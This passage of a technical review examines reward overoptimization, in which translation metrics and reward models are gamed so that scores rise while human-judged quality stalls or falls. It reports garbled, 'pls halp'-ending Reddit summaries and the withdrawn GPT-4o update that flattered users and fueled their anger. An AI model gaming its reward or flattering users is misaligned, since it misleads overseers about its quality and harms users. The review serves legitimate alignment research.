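| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Nearly every score, often including chrF, improved whichever metric was used for filtering, so filtering almost certainly helped. But each of the three filters scored best on its own metric, so the choice of metric determines which filter looks best.

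Language-model judges can show a similar pattern. The main score in *Hy-MT3* averages two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Averaged over the general benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode gets the highest score as a translator, with 94.1 against 92.1 for the runner-up. Under a second judge, built by OpenAI, it drops to fourth, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. This is only weak evidence of self-preference, because the top scores under the second judge are within a point of each other and that judge may also favor related models.

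### Translations that people preferred

Selecting translations by metric can still work. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues were the first to use neural metrics for MBR, in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, and they had professional translators rate the results. The translators rated translations chosen with BLEURT significantly higher than those from beam search, and also above those chosen by MBR with the other metrics tested, including overlap metrics. The BLEURT choices were worded quite differently from beam search's output, so a drop in chrF is weak evidence of worse translation. Pombal and colleagues cite three more studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people preferred the output of metric-based decoding.

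In a later experiment at Google, by contrast, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, 2024) found that choosing translations with a single metric raised the automatic scores, but human raters did not score the results higher than those from greedy decoding. Neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations selected with them and of translations selected with other neural metrics. So a researcher who selected translations with one neural metric and reported scores from another would still have reported an improvement that the raters didn't see.

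The difference is more likely to come from improvements in the translations being compared than from hostility to the method, since Freitag worked on both studies. A metric that can tell bad translations from decent ones is useful when a system often produces bad ones. When nearly all the candidates are good, they differ less in quality, so the metric's quirks account for more of the gap between the highest score and the rest. The 2024 contest fits this explanation. COMET's agreement with people about how Tower compared with its rivals was 0.83 (out of 1) across all of them, but 0.68 against the strongest.

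Kovacs and colleagues got a better result with an ensemble of metrics, whose chosen translations human raters scored higher than those from greedy decoding. An ensemble can, for instance, rank the candidates under each metric and keep the one with the best average rank. Suppose one translation ranks 1st, 9th and 8th among 20 under three metrics, and another ranks 3rd, 2nd and 4th. The first averages 6 and the second 3, so the ensemble keeps the second, even though one metric ranks the first translation best.

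Ensembles of reward models also reduced overoptimization in language-model experiments, though they couldn't remove errors that all the members made. Translation metrics probably share fewer errors than five copies of one reward model do, because different teams built them in different ways. But once a team uses every good metric to select translations, it has none left to test the result and needs people to evaluate the translations.

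### Choosing or correcting the scorer

The standard advice is to evaluate with a metric that played no part in the optimization. Pombal and colleagues tested that advice on the 2024 contest, where they had human scores for every system. They also tested a correction of their own, called MintAdjust, which works as follows:

1. Take translations that no metric helped to choose, such as Tower's greedy output.
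2. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores under chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Score the reranked translations with those four metrics and use the model's prediction in place of their real COMET score.

The prediction is roughly the COMET score that a translation with those other scores would normally get. If MBR selects a passage that COMET overrates but the other metrics don't, the prediction leaves out the excess. The method requires no human ratings.

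They compared the scorers using soft pairwise accuracy. For two systems, a statistical test on the human scores gives a number near 0 if the first system is clearly better and near 1 if it is clearly worse. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second number, and the agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two. If the test on a metric's scores always gave 0.5, which favors neither system, the metric's average agreement would therefore still be at least 0.5. All the comparisons below are between the reranked Tower and another system.

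| Scorer | All rivals | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, used to select Tower's translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| Average of the first four, passage by passage | 0.819 | 0.676 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The held-out metrics did no better than COMET itself, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix the problem by switching scorers. Against the strong rivals, CometKiwi and xCOMET have the same rate of agreement with people to four decimal places. This would happen if both metrics put Tower clearly ahead of every strong rival in every language. Agreement would still be 0.648 in that case, because people often put Tower ahead too.

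Against the strong rivals, chrF scored 0.456, which is worse than a metric that never favored either side. It probably scored Tower too low because MBR had moved the wording away from the references. A held-out scorer can therefore err in either direction, and a drop under a very different scorer is no more trustworthy than a gain under a similar one.

MintAdjust's advantage over uncorrected COMET is 0.0001 across all rivals and 0.007 against the strong ones, where there are only about 32 comparisons. A variant that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems in the contest did better, scoring 0.866 across all rivals. But averaging the same metrics passage by passage gave 0.846, so most of the improvement came from the choice of metrics. Pombal and colleagues chose these metrics by trying many combinations on the data used to evaluate them, so they may not be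 the best choice on new data.

By 2026 the older learned metrics looked even worse. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from that year's WMT evaluation task, which measured how well each scorer agreed with human judgments of translation systems (by soft pairwise accuracy) and of individual translations (by a correlation).

| Scorer | Agreement about systems | Agreement about individual translations |
|---|---|---|
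| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted as a judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted as a judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

A metric that counts shared character sequences now ranked systems more accurately than three neural networks trained on human ratings. Years of optimizing systems against the COMET family could explain this. CometKiwi did worst, and the WMT organizers had supplied its scores for most of the training data they recommended in 2025. But the 2026 task also added instructions about tone, terminology and file formats, which these metrics weren't designed to check, and this might explain the drop even if optimization played no part. CometKiwi's lack of a reference translation can't fully explain its result, since the two language-model judges didn't use one either.

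Large language model judges are currently the best automatic check on translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that they were strong at ranking systems but worse than reference-based metrics at evaluating individual segments. A year later they led on both. They may keep this advantage only while developers don't use them for training or selection.

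### From translation to open-ended responses

Translation should in some ways be an easy case for a learned scorer. The source text determines most of what a good answer must contain, so a system can't raise its score by writing three times as much or flattering the reader, and annotators can point to specific errors. The optimization is also mild. Keeping one of 20 samples allows a KL divergence of at most 3 nats, while the reinforcement-learning runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* moved their policies by more than 100 nats. If related metrics mislead researchers even here, chatbot developers have reason to worry about related reward models.

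Translation is harder in another way, because the best systems have little room left to improve. In 2024 the organizers described the top English-to-Spanish translations as close to flawless. When so little improvement is possible, a proxy gain will be mostly error even if the metric is decent. A chatbot that often gives poor answers has more room to improve, so selection by an equally accurate reward model could keep a larger share of its gain. The share of a proxy gain that is real could therefore be higher or lower in translation than in alignment, and one can't be used to estimate the other.

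The finding about related scorers should carry over better to reward models, because its likely causes aren't specific to translation. Reward models also start from a few popular language models and learn from a few popular sets of human judgments. Pombal and colleagues repeated their MBR experiment with two language-model judges, this time translating from Chinese to English. One, Prometheus 2, is a general-purpose judge of the kind that alignment researchers use. The other, InstructScore, is more specialized and supports only two of the language pairs from WMT's 2023 contest. Its scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

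| Scored by | Greedy decoding | MBR with Prometheus 2 | MBR with InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 | 3.54 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| InstructScore | −6.07 | −5.99 | −4.86 |
| COMET | 81.58 | 80.78 | 81.00 |
| chrF | 49.80 | 46.99 | 47.24 |

Each judge's score rose a lot when that judge was used to select translations and a little when the other was used, while COMET and chrF fell in both cases. Without human ratings, we can't tell which pair of scorers was right. A researcher who had only the two judges' scores would have missed the disagreement.

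## Human evaluation of models trained or selected with a reward model

Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI and Meta published several studies in which people judged outputs optimized against a reward model. The models are old, but the studies are still useful because they compare reward-model scores with many human judgments.

### Summaries under light and heavy optimization

Stiennon and colleagues had people compare their models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF 61% of the time. A model ten times that size, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43% of its comparisons. A 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model won about 70%, or about 65% after a correction for summary length.

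These two RLHF models had moved 18 and 14 nats from their starting points. To see what stronger optimization would do, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, using different KL penalties. Labelers again compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the reward model's scores into a predicted win rate for each policy, which can be compared directly with the labelers' actual win rate.

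People liked the summaries more after light optimization against the reward model. As optimization continued, the actual win rate fell further and further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually people liked the summaries less as their reward-model scores rose.

The published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats convey the rough gist of each post, but they are garbled, and all of them end with a plea such as "pls halp". The summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics included "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise?"

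The pleas for help may come from a flaw in the reward model. Many posts in the dataset ask for advice, so a summary that ends by asking for help is often right. To test cases where that ending is wrong, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about two thirds of the time, and their 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only a quarter of the time. This fits the evidence from gold-model experiments that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

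The researchers also tried best-of-n with n up to 2,048, using either a reward model or ROUGE, a metric that counts words shared with a reference summary. With ROUGE, human preference peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level. At the same average reward, labelers judged best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally good. Gao and colleagues later found differences between the two methods at equal proxy scores, but they had gold scores, which can reveal differences too small to see in a modest number of human judgments.

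### Gains over the starting model

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to search the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum, citing the passages they found. The models first learned to imitate people doing the task. Labelers then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. They used the reward model to pick the best of 64 sampled answers and, separately, to train models with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in a similar sequence, ending with reinforcement learning.

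| Optimized model | Compared with | How often people preferred the optimized model |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, best-of-64 | The same model without selection | 68% |
| WebGPT, reinforcement learning | The same model before reinforcement learning | 58% |
| WebGPT, best-of-64 | Answers by the people it had learned to imitate | 56% |
| WebGPT, best-of-64 | The highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| InstructGPT | A GPT-3 model trained only on demonstrations | 73% |
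| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85% |

The best baseline for judging the effect of a reward model is the same model before it was optimized against that reward model. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3, for example, also includes the benefit of training on human demonstrations. Its win rate over the model trained only on demonstrations is 73%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these win rates correspond to gaps of about 1.7 and 1.0 points, so optimizing against the reward model accounts for roughly three fifths of the total improvement.

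People preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers 68% of the time, a real gain but much smaller than the 98.5% win rate that best-of-64 can reach under its own reward model. Reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-64, and combining the two added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-64 benefits from having 64 attempts at an unpredictable task. They also suggest that their reward model was easier for reinforcement learning to exploit because it had learned mostly from answers produced without reinforcement learning. Much of reinforcement learning's apparent early advantage disappeared once they had carefully tuned the model it started from.

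Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on a separate part of the data and found that it predicted human preference well, except under reinforcement learning, the method more likely to exploit the first reward model. A held-out reward model can therefore be a good check on mild selection, even if it was trained on comparisons from the same pool. Best-of-64 sampling, for example, moves the policy at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence from the original.

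InstructGPT's labelers might have favored it because their own choices had shaped it. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, gave similar results, but they came from the same vendors as the first. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the excluded group 69.6% of the time and those of the training groups 72.4% of the time. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other contractors recruited in the same way, though customers might have different preferences.

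Labelers also put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. This makes it less likely that they preferred InstructGPT only because it met the criteria it had been trained on.

Preference ratings did not reflect some of the declines in performance caused by training. Reinforcement learning made Ouyang and colleagues' model worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They reduced these declines by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, which made little difference to the labelers' ratings. A team that looked only at those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the model with the smaller declines.

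### Llama 2's checks

Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chatbot with RLHF, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The researchers chose among candidate versions by their scores from the latest reward models, and people evaluated only the major versions. Because the researchers relied so heavily on their own reward models, they checked the reward models in several ways.

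Three annotators rated answers to a set of test prompts from 1 to 7, and the answers they rated higher generally got higher reward-model scores. The scores of the newest version could still have been too high.

The researchers also scored their models with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of public preference datasets, and saw no divergence from their own reward models' scores. This model was only partly independent, because their own were also trained on public preference data. Touvron and colleagues think that frequent updates may have prevented a divergence. Each week they collected human comparisons of responses from recent versions of the chatbot, and they retrained the reward models as the data came in. If a policy exploited a flaw in one reward model, its responses could therefore be used to train the next one to correct the flaw. Researchers who optimize against one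 fixed reward model don't have this protection.

Finally, they compared the chatbot with ChatGPT, using three kinds of judge.

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2 against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | 584 on helpfulness, 1,586 on safety | Ahead on both from the third version on |
| GPT-4 | The same | Ahead by less, but with a win rate above 60% |
| People | About 4,000 on helpfulness | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

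With ties counted as half, the human win rate is about 52%, so people rated the two chatbots nearly equal. Part of the difference from the GPT-4 evaluation may come from the prompts, since the human evaluation used a different set with no coding or reasoning questions. The table also compares Llama 2 with a rival rather than with its own earlier versions, so it can't show how much of the gain from RLHF also appears in human ratings.

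The third version was also worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, a loss that did not show up in the reward scores. The researchers noticed it by reading the model's output. They had trained this version only on samples from the one before it, and they fixed the problem by including the best samples from all earlier rounds.

### Disagreement, sample size and cost

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, especially when the responses are close in quality. Agreement among Llama 2's raters scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was toward the low end for the comparison with ChatGPT. Stiennon and colleagues found that two labelers agreed on 71% of pairs of summaries from a model trained by imitation, but only about 60% of pairs from the RLHF model of the same size. The reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from 70% to 62%, so it still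 predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. Training had probably removed many of the obvious faults that make a comparison easy.

Disagreement pulls human win rates toward 50%. Suppose that every rater picks the better response with the same probability p, whatever the pair. Two raters then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

In Stiennon and colleagues' main evaluation, labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which gives a probability of p = 84% that a labeler picks the better response. A model whose responses were always better would therefore win only 84% of comparisons. If WebGPT's labelers disagreed as much, their 68% preference for best-of-64 would mean the selected answer was better about 77% of the time. Comparing 68% with the reward model's 98.5% therefore exaggerates how much of the gain was false.

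This correction is only rough, because raters make fewer mistakes when one response is clearly better. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, yet they preferred its responses to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. The formula gives a rate about that high only if every InstructGPT response was better, which is unlikely.

Detecting small improvements takes many comparisons. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 10 points with 100 comparisons, 3 points with 1,000 and 1.5 points with 4,000. If two methods each beat the same baseline about two thirds of the time, measuring the difference between them to within 3 points would take about 1,900 comparisons for each method. Some recent studies that report both automatic and human scores are much smaller. Shen and colleagues' human check covered 100 math problems, and the votes on images from Flow-GRPO and GDRO covered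 20 sets.

Asking several people about each pair makes the labels more reliable. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, the majority choice of three labelers matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. But they usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs, and their training data still took thousands of hours to label. Nakano and colleagues avoided some human labeling by using their held-out reward model to study how performance changed with the amount of data and model size.

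### Predicting the gain from repeated ratings

If human evaluation is too expensive to repeat for every method, a team could try to predict the result from existing ratings. Choi and colleagues do this with datasets in which several people rated each item. Their formula for the human gain after a model moves d nats is a√d + bd, where b describes how the gain departs from a√d as optimization gets stronger.

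Some of the tests use one person's ratings as the proxy, so each item also needs ratings from other people. If the same person's ratings also measured the result, items that this person had overrated would count as improvements. The other raters' average provides a separate standard. Extra ratings also help when the proxy is a reward model or a language-model judge, because they make the human average less noisy. A second expert rating for each summary reduced the typical error in b by about a third.

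For each test, Choi and colleagues estimated a and b from 30% of the items. They then gave more weight to those remaining items that had higher proxy scores, as ideal reinforcement learning would, and calculated how much this raised the average human rating. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the data. The table shows the results at 0.10 nats, the largest amount of optimization in their main tests. The rows use different rating scales, so they can't be compared directly.

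| Items | Proxy | Actual human gain | Average error of the prediction | Average error without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | One human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries | GPT-4o as judge | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations | One human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories | One human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The average error was between 4% and 17% of the gain, and including b reduced it in every case, though hardly at all for stories. These are good predictions, but the test was fairly easy. The items used for the estimate and those used for the test could share prompts and come from the same systems, and nobody trained a model or generated new text.

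The optimization was also very gentle. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 nats raises the average score by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for best-of-2 and 1.77 for best-of-16. Choi and colleagues looked at 2,101 combinations of a proxy, a dataset and a value of n from 2 to 64. Only four were within the range they had tested, and all four had proxies that gave most items the same top score.

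The formula is less reliable at larger values of d because it keeps only the first two terms of a series. The largest dropped term grows in proportion to d√d, which increases about eightyfold from 0.10 nats to the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, while √d increases about fourfold. Strong optimization also gives more weight to the highest-scoring responses, and a few hundred rated items may include hardly any of them. A negative b means that the gain is starting to level off, but it doesn't show whether quality will later fall, as it did for the Reddit summaries.

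Actual training can depart from the prediction even within the tested range. In the paper's DPO experiment, which had no human raters, checkpoints that had moved no more than 0.10 nats gained 0.021 on average. The prediction was off by an average of 0.017, almost as much as the gain itself. It was close to the gain an ideal optimizer could get by reweighting, which was twice the actual gain.

The method takes little work where it applies. Rating 300 items a second time takes 300 extra judgments, which a team can reuse for any new proxy that scores the same items. But if the team changes what it asks raters to judge, it needs new ratings.

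### The GPT-4o update

People can be misled too. Nakano and colleagues found that labelers had trouble spotting subtle made-up details, and they warn that their training rewards the model for citing whatever sources labelers find convincing. OpenAI had a related problem with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, which flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the evidence it had before the release.

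| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) | OpenAI had none |

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI also looks at such ratings in its user trials, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial was therefore not fully independent of the training, even though its judges were real users. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well in both training and the trial.

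The expert testers used a different standard, which included OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. They hadn't been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update because users in the trial had responded well.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes together caused the problem: the new reward weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behavior even when user trials look good.

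## Whether an accurate reward model makes its own score trustworthy

A reward model that usually picks the better of two responses on a benchmark can still give misleading scores to an optimized model, because optimization changes the responses being scored. A researcher who can't afford human evaluation may cite benchmark accuracy as a reason to trust the scores, but some of the reward models that Liu, Yi and colleagues tested on HH-RLHF would fail even that check.

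### What benchmark accuracy measures

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with responses already sorted into better and worse. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

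If scores and quality both follow bell curves, accuracy determines how well they correlate, and therefore how much of a best-of-n gain is real:

correlation = sin(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

An accuracy of 75% gives a correlation of 0.71. But the formula requires the accuracy on pairs of ordinary responses from one policy to one prompt, and benchmarks often use easier pairs. One of Malik and colleagues' reward models scored 85.9% on RewardBench but only 60.8% on a test from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which the right and wrong answers to each question come from the same language model. The formula would give correlations of 0.90 and 0.33. It is only approximate for answers that are simply right or wrong, but the choice of pairs clearly matters a lot.

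RewardBench's math pairs show how a reward model can get a high score for the wrong reason. People wrote the correct solutions, which average 219 tokens, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the wrong ones, which tend to be longer. A reward model that favors short answers will therefore do well. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that a small OpenAssistant reward model was right on 95.1% of these pairs. When GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step, the reward model's accuracy fell to 20.2%.

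They then used 14 reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each of 500 math problems. With the OpenAssistant model, 26.2% of the chosen answers were correct, the lowest figure. With a Qwen reward model that had scored only 66.4% on RewardBench's math pairs, 52.8% were correct, the second highest.

Kim and colleagues tried 16 ways of building a benchmark from the same problems. The table shows how well five of them predicted results for one policy, MetaMath-Mistral-7B. Each figure is r², the share of the variation between reward models that a straight-line fit explains. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the published scores.

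| Responses in the benchmark | Best-of-64 accuracy | Accuracy after PPO | Degree of overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human solution, one wrong GPT-4 solution (RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o solutions in three styles, right and wrong (like RM-Bench) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| One GPT-4o solution, one wrong answer from a randomly chosen model | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Three right and three wrong answers from various models, credit only if every right answer beats every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
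| The same six answers, average over all nine pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The best designs use several answers from a variety of models, with no obvious difference in length or style between right and wrong ones.

The last column gives the degree of overoptimization. Kim and colleagues plot accuracy as n rises to 1,024, first with the reward model choosing the answers and then with the choice based on correctness itself, which gives the ideal curve. They divide the area between the two curves by the area under the ideal one. The name is a little misleading, since a reward model that chose at random would score about 1 without ever making the answers worse. The measure is also almost the same as best-of-64 accuracy, which is one point on the reward model's curve, so the close agreement between those two columns isn't surprising.

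Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark to match this degree as closely as possible. The strict scoring rule matches it best, but averaging over pairs predicts the PPO results better. The degree also depends on choices such as the optimization method, so a benchmark tuned to it may work for only one setup. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin because only ten reward models went through PPO with this policy, and the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could be due to chance.

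Even a well-designed benchmark is also limited because its responses are chosen before optimization begins. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) varied the quality of the responses in their test pairs. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the pairs contrasted middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, it was most predictive when the pairs contrasted very good responses with middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model's mistakes on high-quality responses matter more. Reward models also have different flaws, so a shared benchmark can't include in advance all the responses that a policy will find by exploiting a particular model.

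### Four studies with different correlations

Wen, Kim, Frick, Malik and their respective colleagues all studied whether more accurate reward models lead to better results, but their findings vary widely.

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Measure of the result | Correlation with benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Share of the possible gold gain | 0.75 |
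| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Share of the possible gold gain | 0.64 |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Best-of-64 | Correct math answers | 0.18 to 0.97, depending on the benchmark |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Correct math answers | 0.06 to 0.91, depending on the benchmark |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Average over seven tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Average over nine tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without three deliberately bad reward models |
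| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes by the public | 0.77 for their own benchmark, negative for RewardBench |

The ranges for Kim and colleagues cover the five designs above. The figures for Malik and colleagues' PPO runs are calculated from their published scores.

Wen and colleagues trained their ten reward models from one Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. They measured the result as

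share of the possible gain = gold gain from optimizing the proxy / gold gain from optimizing the gold model

The most accurate proxy often didn't produce the best policy. Its policy's mean reciprocal rank was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 1 if it had always ranked first and 0.31 if the order were random. Proxies of similar accuracy also behaved differently as n grew. Quality hardly fell under one gold model, but under another it fell with nearly every proxy.

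These reward models share a base model and differ mainly in label noise, so accuracy should be a better guide here than among reward models that different developers built in different ways. The correlation of 0.87 in *RewardBench 2* is still higher, partly because its 113 reward models range from very poor to very good, and large differences are easier to predict than small ones. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger policies answered so many questions correctly that the choice among 16 responses revealed less about the reward model. The benchmark might therefore be a weaker predictor of best-of-n performance with a strong policy.

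### Training against the reward model

In all three studies that tried both methods, reward-model accuracy generally predicted best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results. The contrast is sharpest in Malik and colleagues' 17 PPO runs, which all started from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. That starting policy averaged 54.1 on the tests used for PPO. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

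| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

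The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were the best at choosing among samples but hardly improved the policy through PPO. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point difference on the benchmark barely changed the PPO results. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

The positive correlation across all 17 runs depends on the three reward models with flipped labels. Without them, higher benchmark scores go with worse PPO results, although benchmark score still correlates with best-of-16 performance at 0.66 for the same 14 reward models. The PPO figures are also optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later decline.

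Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a Llama base model, so in this experiment a difference in later training was enough to cause problems. Other studies fit this rule less well. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, proxies from a different family kept about as much of their gain as those from the policy's own family. Frick and colleagues saw no improvement when they trained a Llama 3.1 model against a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1, but the model did improve with a reward model from the InternLM family. Lineage may matter mainly for some training methods or some tests.

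Another explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their size. Suppose one reward model gives three responses 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. They have the same accuracy and make the same best-of-n choices, but the second gives a much weaker training signal unless its scores are rescaled. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore argues that the variance of the scores matters as well as accuracy. This could explain why an accurate reward model produces little improvement, but not why a policy's reward rises while the quality of its responses falls.

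Some mistakes also do more harm than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops accuracy measures that penalize a wrong ranking according to its likely effect on training. These usually predict the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy makes a rising reward believable. They trained Qwen3-8B separately against two reward models, both of them language models that explain their reasoning before choosing the better response.

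| | Qwen3-14B as judge | RRM-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choices on HelpSteer3 with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Reward during training | Rose | Rose |
| Performance on other tests | Improved | Collapsed |

Nobody could have predicted this difference from the accuracies or the reward curves. Lai and colleagues attribute it to the judges' reasons for their preferences. For example, when someone says their presentation went badly, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained against that judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. This explanation is plausible, but the two judges could also differ in other ways, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote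 the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

### When people judge the result

Frick and colleagues used people's votes to judge models trained with reward-model scores. They picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used these scores to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and a few unmodified ones. The researchers' online summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, also gives each reward model's accuracy on earlier votes about hard prompts.

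| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (the original model) | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
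| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could see, and a fifth produced a small one that might be due to chance. On the usual scale, the best model's 38-point lead means it would win about 55% of comparisons with the original. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models did better, other things being equal, but here the largest reward model came last.

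The correlation of 0.77 between Frick and colleagues' benchmark and the Arena scores is encouraging but very uncertain, because with nine reward models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and types of prompt with the same nine outcomes, so the highest correlation would be high partly by luck. Rating each reward model by its weaker categories raised the correlation to 0.80. That increase makes sense if a policy exploits whatever its reward model judges badly, but it comes from the same nine results.

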